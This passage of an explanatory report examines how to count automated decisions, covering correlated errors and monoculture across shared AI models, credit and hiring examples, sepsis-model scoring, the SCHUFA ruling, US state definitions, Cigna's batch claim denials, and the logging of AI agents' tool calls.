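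If 300 of the 500 lenders adopt the vendor's model, it accounts for 60 percent of the decisions, and the square of 0.6 is 0.36. The other 200 lenders still account for 0.2 percent each, and their squares add up to 0.0008. The total is 0.3608, and 1 divided by 0.3608 is about 2.8. The country still has 500 lenders, but judgement is as concentrated as if fewer than three equal-sized sources made all the decisions.

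This result depends heavily on whether the 300 deployments really share a model:

| What the 300 lenders use | Number of sources, with the 200 human-run lenders | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 201 | 2.8 |
| Two models, each with 30 percent of all decisions | 202 | 5.5 |
| Three models, each with 20 percent | 203 | 8.3 |
| A separate model at each lender | 500 | 500 |

In a dispute like the one over Workday, the two sides could arrive at 2.8 and 500 from the same records. Counting two almost identical versions of the model as separate sources would nearly double the effective number, even if hardly any applicant's score had changed.

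The figure of 2.8 also assumes that each human-run lender is one source. A lender with ten underwriters who judge independently is arguably ten sources, but counting ten at each of the 200 lenders still gives about 2.8, because the model's 60 percent share largely determines the result. A source shared by the human-run lenders would matter more. If all 200 followed the same lending manual exactly, there would be two sources with 60 and 40 percent of the decisions, and the effective number would be 1.9.

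The calculation also assumes, more doubtfully, that underwriters at the 300 lenders with the model use no judgement of their own. If they often learn things that the model doesn't take into account, as the underwriter in the opening example did when he phoned the applicant, 2.8 is too low. The figure measures how concentrated the scoring is, not whether a shared model also makes final outcomes at different institutions more alike.

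### Counting firms or the people who work for them

A count of institutions that use AI has the same weakness, because it gives a corner shop and a national bank equal weight. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms and 56.2 percent of employment, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95 percent of firms and 26.6 percent of employment. If all firms with at least 250 employees used AI and no others did, fewer than 1 percent of firms would use it, but those firms would employ more than half of all employees.

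The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8 percent said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20 percent among those with four or fewer. Poleg, in *AI adoption by firm size*, charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026 and shows the same pattern, with use rising from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

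The share of firms that use AI is higher when researchers weight each firm by its number of employees, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. It also reports that workers use AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

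Allen reports a much wider gap, between the 18 percent and an estimate that 78 percent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. The estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives. Allen thinks the gap is mainly due to the surveys' different units and samples, but the working paper suggests that weighting explains only a small part of it. Weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

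Most of the difference must therefore have other causes, and Allen suggests several. Executives may know more about AI in their firms than Census survey respondents do, or may feel pressure to report using it. The Census respondents may also think only of more substantial uses.

Older Census figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". On that wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10 percent. By the end of the year, with a broader question, the share was about 18 percent. Much of this apparent near-doubling within a few months probably comes from the new wording.

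Neither version of the figure measures decisions. A firm with 10,000 employees counts in full even if only its marketing department uses AI, and in the working paper 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Weighting lenders by the number of applications they receive would be a better way to compare them than weighting them by staff. The company that runs the invented country's card system screens 500 million payments a year but might employ fewer people than a supermarket chain that uses AI only to write advertisements.

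## How many separate judgements are made when institutions share a model?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so about 125 people get no offer. If all three use one model with the same threshold, they all reject the same people, so 500 get no offer.

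In both cases, the employers make 3,000 decisions and 1,500 offers, and each employer rejects 500 applicants. With the shared model, 500 people get three offers each, while independent employers spread the same number of offers over 875 people. This difference shows up only if someone follows the same applicants from one employer to the next.

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Most institutions' judgements are neither fully independent nor identical, so counting the separate judgements requires measuring how much they overlap.

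### A formula for overlapping judgements

Suppose n lenders each estimate, with some error, the chance that the same borrower will default. The average of the n estimates is more reliable than a single one because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated and each has variance σ² (its average squared size), the variance of the average is σ²/n.

Errors that tend to go in the same direction cancel less. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two lenders, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

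σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where (n − 1)ρ comes from each error's overlap with the n − 1 others. Now let m be the number of unrelated estimates whose average would be equally reliable. That average has variance σ²/m, and setting the two variances equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 100 lenders and a correlation of 0.5, m is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Survey statisticians make the same adjustment when they interview several people from one village, whose answers tend to be alike.

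| Correlation between errors | 10 institutions | 100 institutions | 1,000 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many institutions there are. Even with a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most research, 1,000 institutions make the equivalent of fewer than ten separate judgements.

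The formula assumes that all lenders are equally accurate and weights them equally. Some pairs of lenders can be more correlated than others, since using the average correlation over all pairs gives the right answer. When lenders are perfectly correlated within a source and uncorrelated between sources, the formula gives the same result as the effective number based on market shares. For the invented country's 500 lenders, both calculations give 2.8.

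The correlation between institutions' verdicts can make them look less independent than they are. Ten lenders who all refuse a bankrupt applicant, for example, may have reached that decision separately from the same facts. The correlation between their errors is a better measure of independence, but it is often unavailable for real decisions because a lender rarely learns whether a person it refused would have repaid.

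The formula also describes the reliability of an average, whereas a job applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Suppose 100 employers each reject half of all applicants, and the correlation between their verdicts is about 0.5. If they all follow a shared score for half of the applicants and judge the other half independently, a quarter of all applicants get no offer. If instead half of the applicants are weak and half are strong, and each employer independently rejects 85 percent of the weak ones and 15 percent of the strong ones, fewer than one applicant in ten million is rejected by all 100. The formula gives about 2 in both cases, so anyone who wants to know how many people are rejected everywhere has to measure it directly.

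### Different models, similar mistakes

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed such a measure in *Picking on the Same Person*. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. For the three employers with a shared model, the ratio is 50 / 12.5, or 4.

They then tested whether models that learn from the same data fail the same people. Using 1,000 German credit records and a large US census survey, they trained models to predict, for example, whether a loan was good or whether a person had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of records with models that each had a separate sample from the same source. Error rates were almost identical, but the models with a common sample generally failed the same individuals more often. In some runs,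 however, separate samples led to as much overlap in failures or more. Overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups can miss people whom every model fails.

In a second experiment, Bommasani and his co-authors used foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They expected that adapting one foundation model to two tasks would produce more overlap in failures than training two models from scratch. But when the tasks were to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, the failures of the models trained from scratch overlapped most. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader training stopped the adapted models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. Knowing which components two systems share is therefore not enough to tell how often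 they fail the same people.

Systems from separate companies can also fail together. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested commercial systems from firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. For each of three tasks, they compared three systems on the same examples, using eleven datasets in all. The table below shows one dataset per task. The third column is the product of the three error rates, which is how often all three systems would be wrong if they erred independently.

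| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive or negative texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Updates did little to reduce shared failures. When a company improved its system between 2020 and 2022, only about 10 percent of the examples it corrected were ones that both rivals also got wrong, although such examples made up 27 percent of its earlier errors. On the WAIMAI dataset, Amazon's update corrected 78 examples that all three systems had got wrong, but introduced errors on 78 others that its rivals already got wrong.

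Some examples are harder than others, and hard examples produce shared errors even when the systems have no component in common. Toups and colleagues estimated that difficulty alone could account for the overlap only if about a quarter of the examples were some 3.5 times as hard as the average. They regard that as extreme and conclude that difficulty is part of the explanation. They suspect that common training data also contributes but couldn't test this, because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

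Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. In one dataset, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among these at random would agree a third of the time, but the real models agreed 60 percent of the time. In a larger dataset, the models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

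Models from the same company or with the same underlying design overlapped more. Accurate models also overlapped more than weak ones, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although no public statement links the two. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options may be more tempting than others.

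In one experiment, 20 language models from five companies rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms advertised the same job, and each used a different model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If the firms had picked at random, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3 percent, would have had no interview. With the models, about 20 percent had none. Five or six independent firms would leave out that many, so by this measure the 20 models made fewer than six separate judgements. The true number may be higher, because some CVs may have fitted the job so poorly that any competent recruiter would have rejected them.

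The formula gives an even lower figure. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, so 20 models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues measured errors against human ratings of the same CVs, and any mistake in a human rating counts as an error that all 20 models share.

The newest models in the simulation date from 2024. If the pattern holds, more accurate successors may overlap more. Either way, an official who counts each vendor's model separately will probably overstate the number of separate judgements.

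### Real applicants at several employers

These experiments used test questions and simulated firms, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) follows real applicants across several employers that screened them with algorithms. Forty-two models from one vendor, pymetrics, each screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model.

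More applicants were rejected everywhere than if the decisions had been independent. An applicant would have to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if employers decided independently. The 25 algorithmic decisions therefore protected an applicant from rejection everywhere about as well as 10 independent ones. That is a reduction of 60 percent, compared with 67 percent in the example of the three employers, where three decisions counted as one.

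For comparison, the study looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Assuming that the companies decided independently gave a very accurate prediction of how often applicants were rejected by every company they applied to. The comparison is not exact, because researchers write the applications for such experiments themselves and usually make them similar in quality, so employers have fewer real differences to agree on.

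### People also judge alike

One objection to all these comparisons is that human judgements overlap too. Loan officers attend the same courses and follow the same rules, and recruiters share many prejudices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point but add that prejudice varies between companies. In one study they cite, 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview.

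Toups and colleagues compared people and models on 656 photographs of skin lesions that two dermatologists and two models had classified as malignant or benign. Both pairs misclassified the same photographs more often than independent judges would, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. But the overlap in the models' errors varied with skin tone. For the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than independence would predict, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. Two doctors are too few to support a general claim about people, but the result is evidence against assuming by default that human judgements are independent.

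The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated loss of separate judgements. Suppose that the errors of 100 human-run lenders have a correlation of 0.2, and that adopting a common model raises it to 0.9. By the formula, the number of separate judgements falls from 4.8 to 1.1. Someone who assumed that the human lenders were independent would report a fall from 100 to 1.1, most of which would come from that assumption.

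Human review can also reduce the overlap that a shared model creates. If underwriters at different lenders overrule the same software for their own reasons, their final decisions overlap less than the software's recommendations do.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Overlap can also lower the quality of decisions, even when the shared algorithm is better than anyone's own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators err independently. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

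A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose only one of three candidates is good. Each firm's evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 52 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 18 percent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, and the good candidate is one of them 82 percent of the time. If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that hires first gets the good candidate 50 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm gets the good candidate if its evaluator ranks that person above the other remaining candidate. The chance of this is 65 percent, which is the 50 percent chance that the evaluator ranks the good candidate first plus half of the 30 percent chance that it ranks that person second. The chance that one of the two firms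 hires the good candidate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5 percent.

So the two firms do slightly better overall when each uses its own evaluator, but neither has a reason to keep its own. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 41.25% | 40.6% |
| The algorithm | 42.75% | 41.0% |

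Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a chance of 41 percent instead of 41.25 percent.

The general proof depends on two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. So a firm that hires second does better with a new independent ranking than with the next name on the list its rival has already used. If the algorithm and the firm's own evaluator are equally accurate, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. This preference weakens as the algorithm gets more accurate, until the firm has no preference between the two.

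The second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the best candidate is then more likely to be still available. At a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator, but would do better if both firms used evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms prefer to use it, yet both are worse off than before it existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

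The theorem shows that this can happen at some level of accuracy, but it does not happen if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example, if the algorithm ranked the good candidate last only 17 percent of the time, the firms' combined chance of hiring that candidate would be 83 percent, higher than with their own evaluators. Hedden and Raghavan call the loss in this model modest. They also cite later work showing that when firms choose freely among shared and independent rankings, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable.

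### Is monoculture harmful?

Raghavan, who also co-wrote the 2021 proof, and Hedden argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. They reject the most common objection, that it shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose whom to hire.

In the example of the three employers, suppose each has 250 vacancies. With the shared model, all three make offers to the same 500 people, which leaves 250 of the 750 jobs unfilled, so the employers go further down the list. Independent employers make offers to 875 people between them for 750 jobs, so they have to be stricter. In both cases 750 people find work and 250 don't. The gap between 12.5 and 50 percent exists only while the threshold stays fixed.

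A simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. When all the firms used the same model, the people who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also helped less. Applicants who sent 30 were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

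Some critics care whether a person's CV ever reaches a human reader, even if the number of jobs is fixed. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the 2022 experiments, holds that only people who get past the software had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They also doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that a whole group, such as an ethnic group, goes without work. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group loses out. If none does, sharing one prevents this, while a mixture of algorithms could still produce it by chance.

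They think objections about people's control over their own prospects apply to both shared and separate judgements. A single algorithm gives applicants one system to game, but when firms judge differently, people who have the means to send more applications gain an advantage.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms have more information between them than one comparable algorithm, and in their simulations the independent ones chose better candidates. Independent algorithms also explore more. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past someone's profile, the platform may stop showing it and never discover that the person was good, whereas a separate platform might discover this. They prove, for a simple case with two options, that over a long period people who all learn from one shared record are more likely to miss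 the better option than people in separate groups.

Their answer is to combine the independent algorithms into one that averages the scores. In the simulations, this combined algorithm chose better candidates than the separate ones. They admit that it may be impractical, because someone would have to collect all the information that firms now gather separately.

The reply about jobs seems right where the number of places is fixed, but many decisions have no fixed number of places. Suppose three agencies pay different benefits and use the same model to detect fraud. A claimant whom the model wrongly flags loses all three payments, and no other claimant receives the money instead. The original arithmetic therefore applies, and the shared model leaves more people with nothing than separate models would. Hedden and Raghavan accept the general point, using film awards as their example, and leave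 medicine and criminal justice to later work.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue against monoculture on grounds that don't depend on how many places there are. They borrow the idea of a bottleneck, a point that people must pass to reach many of the things they want in life. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it almost always rules people out. They imagine a society where the only good career is being a warrior and everyone takes the same test at sixteen. Even if every child had the same training, people with other talents would have no other way to succeed, and the test's flaws would affect everyone. On this view, having several separate judgements is valuable even if it doesn't change how many people succeed. Hedden and Raghavan's combined algorithm would use more information than any single firm has,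 but anyone it rated too low would get the same low rating everywhere.

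## What counts as one decision?

In the example of the three employers, each employer said yes or no once to each of 1,000 applicants, so there were 3,000 decisions. Real systems often produce many outputs about a person before anyone says yes or no. Counting each output as a decision can make the total hundreds of times larger for the same work.

### Scoring patients every 15 minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics reduce the risk of death. Epic, an American company that makes software for patient records, supplies hundreds of hospitals with a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October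 2019.

The model calculated a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The first row of the table uses an assumed average stay of five days, and the other figures come from the study.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Scores, if stays averaged five days | about 18.5 million |
| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Patients | 27,697 |
| Stays in which the score reached the alert threshold of 6 | 6,971 (18% of stays) |
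| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7% of stays) |
| Stays with sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of stays with sepsis) |

The last row comes closest to counting the cases in which the model could have changed the treatment, because it includes patients with sepsis whom the model flagged but doctors did not treat in time. There were only 183 of them, compared with millions of scores.

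Most of the scores were not tied to any decision. If a patient's score is 2 at 3:00 a.m. and still 2 at 3:15, nobody has decided anything. An alert is more like a decision because a clinician is expected to respond to it. At a hospital that Aquino describes in the magazine *CAP Today*, the clinician can open a set of treatment orders or record that the symptoms don't fit sepsis, that treatment is already in place, or that the patient needs further assessment. The last response leaves the decision open. The hospital's alert threshold is 6 percent in the emergency department and 8 percent on the wards, so a patient with a steady score of 7 percent would set off an alert in the emergency department but not on the wards.

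Alerts can be counted once per patient or each time a patient's score crosses a threshold. Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, reports that if the Michigan model had alerted only once per patient, clinicians would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one who eventually had sepsis. If they had re-evaluated a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case. Part of the difference comes from the shorter time window. Epic disputed the study.

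These units are easy to mix up. The study's abstract reports 6,971 alerts "of all 38 455 hospitalized patients", but 38,455 is the number of stays. It also reports 21,904 women, or 57 percent. That is the share of stays; as a share of patients it would be 79 percent, so a woman admitted twice must have been counted twice.

The unit also affects how accurate a model seems. A common measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case with sepsis higher than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong and his co-authors found 0.63 per hospital stay for the first version of Epic's model, much worse than Epic had reported. Epic has since released a second version, for which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found between 0.82 and 0.92 over 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, though with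 many false alarms.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers judge such models by patient, for instance by each patient's highest score. Suppose a patient's score stays low for two days and passes the threshold an hour before sepsis begins. Judged by the highest score, the model has one hit for this patient. If we instead judge every score separately by whether the patient developed sepsis during the stay, the same model has nearly 200 misses and only a few hits.

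The hospital stay seems the best of these units for counting decisions, because the question is whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis during the stay, and the scores and alerts are steps towards answering it. Counting only stays with an alert would leave out the model's most serious failures. It gave no alert in 1,709 of the stays with sepsis, and in 40 percent of those, or nearly 700, the patient didn't get timely antibiotics either.

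### When a credit score is the decision

Banks in Germany buy credit scores from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to keep up with their payments. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision, which would make the score one step in the lender's decision.

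The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The judgment interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the article has three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was over whether a score could be a decision. Nobody disputed that software alone produced the score, or that the article covers the refusal of credit.

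The Court held that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person, as the law firm Michalsons reports. It relied on the German court's description, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

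This can lead to double counting. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, gets a SCHUFA score for each and draws strongly on every score. The bank's records show 1,000 decisions, and under the judgment SCHUFA has also made 1,000. Adding the two counts gives 2,000 decisions about 1,000 applications.

SCHUFA couldn't count its automated decisions from its own records. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that a score's effect depends mainly on how much weight lenders give it. The same score for the same person can therefore be an automated decision at one bank and only a step towards a decision at another.

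The judgment also changes who is recorded as the decision-maker. In the invented country, 300 lenders use one vendor's model for 600,000 applications. If the vendor supplied finished scores and every lender relied heavily on them, the records would show one company making 600,000 decisions instead of 300 lenders making 2,000 each. This would be more accurate about who judged the applicants. But the lenders still chose to buy the scores and set their own cut-offs, so a good record would name both the vendor and the lenders.

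The Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly". If "almost all cases" is the standard, the American mortgage lenders that Bhutta and his co-authors studied would probably not meet it, because they refused only about 60 percent of the applications that the software had rejected. The Court left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

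### California and Colorado

Two American states have each defined which decisions matter. Their definitions cover similar subjects but differ on the role software must play in the decision.

California's privacy agency approved its rules on 24 July 2025, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expected them to take effect on 1 January 2026. The final version gives businesses until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions. Under the rules, a "significant decision" is one that provides or denies a person financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. But the rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output "without human involvement".

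Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a reviewer meets all these conditions, the software falls outside the definition, as the National Law Review notes, and the business avoids the duties that come with it.

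Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned at the time that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

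The Colorado law covers "consequential decisions" about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Software counts if it "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law still applies if someone reviews the output. A person can request a human review after an unfavourable outcome, and the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

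The woman's car loan would count in Colorado, because her score was on the underwriter's screen and presumably affected his decision. It would probably not count in California, because he looked into her income himself and was free to approve or refuse. It might or might not count under the American federal inventory's "principal basis" test.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. The software refuses 100 of them automatically, a clerk decides another 300 by following the score alone, and underwriters weigh the score against the documents for the remaining 600. Counting only decisions without a human signature gives 100. California's test gives 400, because the clerk's review isn't thorough enough to count as human involvement. Colorado's test gives 1,000, as long as the score had some effect on the underwriters' decisions. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the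 number of automated loan decisions.

Colorado's law narrows the count further by excluding fraud prevention, advertising, content moderation and routine scheduling. It also exempts hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law from nearly all its duties, except for employment decisions, so the count would miss most medical decisions even though healthcare is on the list. Neither state wrote its definition for statistics. Colorado requires businesses to keep records for three years to show that they comply, but not to publish how many decisions those records cover.

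### Doctors who sign in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, could reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, they had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

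According to a summary by Consumer Action (2023), an algorithm flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the tests or treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. The tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's) quotes a former Cigna doctor who said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". An excerpt published by Public Citizen reports that one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

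At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If every batch had 50 claims, the doctors would have signed 6,000 times. Counting by signature could therefore give 6,000 human decisions or 300,000, depending on whether the unit is the click or the claim. Either way, the denials would count as human decisions, though the doctors contributed very little judgement.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that nobody was denied care because the review came after treatment. But a patient who was denied payment could still be left with the bill for a test they had already had. If software approved the matching claims without a doctor, those approvals were the most fully automated decisions in the process, and they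 aren't among the 300,000. Counting only the denials would then understate how many decisions the system made and make it look harsher than it was.

A quick signature also doesn't prove that a denial was wrong. If a claim lacks the required diagnosis code, a doctor who spent ten minutes on the file might reach the same result. The time spent is evidence about who exercised judgement, though an average can hide a few claims that somebody read carefully. But under California's test, a doctor who never opened the file has not analysed the other relevant information, so a count based on that test would treat these denials as automated.

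Insurers could use their software to log what a signature leaves out, such as whether the reviewer opened the file, how long it stayed open and how often the reviewer changed the proposed outcome. None of these proves that someone thought about the case, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A log showing that nobody opened the file is much clearer evidence that nobody considered the case.

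### AI agents and their logs

AI agents are language models that can act through software tools, for instance by opening a file, running a program or sending an email. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A person may give an agent one instruction and get back one result, with dozens of tool calls in between.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains the logs of coding agents that worked on public GitHub projects between May 2025 and September 2026. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. A developer assigns a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and the agent works on it in one or more sessions. The last column shows the dataset's totals divided by the number of tasks.

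| Unit | Total | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 363,624 | 1 |
| Sessions | 635,886 | 1.7 |
| Tool calls | 28,487,431 | 78 |
| Log entries | 75,631,136 | 208 |

About 40 percent of the tool calls were file operations such as viewing, searching and editing. A person fixing the same fault would also open and search files, but nobody would record each of these actions as a decision.

Even the word "session" has no fixed meaning. Richards and his co-authors use it for a single run of the agent, whereas other researchers often use it for a whole conversation, which is closer to a task. The choice affects how large the dataset looks next to SWE-chat, an earlier collection of agent logs. The dataset has 20 times as many tasks as SWE-chat has conversations, but less than 3 times as many sessions as SWE-chat has user prompts.

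A change in logging can also look like a change in use. The number of sessions rose sharply for two weeks in late 2025, when 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions were requests to review code. Such sessions were rare before and after. The researchers suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions and then stopped.

Smaller studies also find many steps per request. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) counted 5,816 tool calls in 153 session files from a workshop for biologists who maintain scientific databases, or about 38 per session. In the software project that *Codified Context* (2026) describes, people wrote 2,801 prompts over 283 sessions, and the agents took 16,522 turns on their own, about six for each prompt.

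The number of steps also depends on the model. On *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of 153 everyday online tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 61 tool calls and 710 web requests per task, while Qwen 3.5 made 37 tool calls and 535 web requests. If a company replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen 3.5, its tool calls could fall by about 40 percent with no change in the number of tasks.

Some companies can see only the individual steps of a task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that other businesses use to build products on its models. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same task, and it acknowledges that its sample over-represents tasks that take many calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, but its share of tasks could be much smaller. If 100 coding tasks took 78 calls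 each and 900 refund requests took three each, coding would account for 10 percent of the tasks and 74 percent of the calls.

The same problem affects Anthropic's figures on oversight. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of tool calls had a person involved in some way, which it considers an upper bound, and that 0.8 percent were irreversible. A share of calls can't be read as a share of tasks. Suppose an agent makes 78 calls to complete a task and a developer checks only the finished work. The developer has reviewed the task but none of the individual calls, so the rate of human review is 100 percent if we count tasks and zero if we count calls.

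Agents also have more ways to change things than they used to. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents, and separated those that read or analyse data from those that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that act rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use over 16 months. A count of steps is more informative if it separates these types, because an agent that reads a benefit claim forty times affects the claimant much less than one that stops a payment once.

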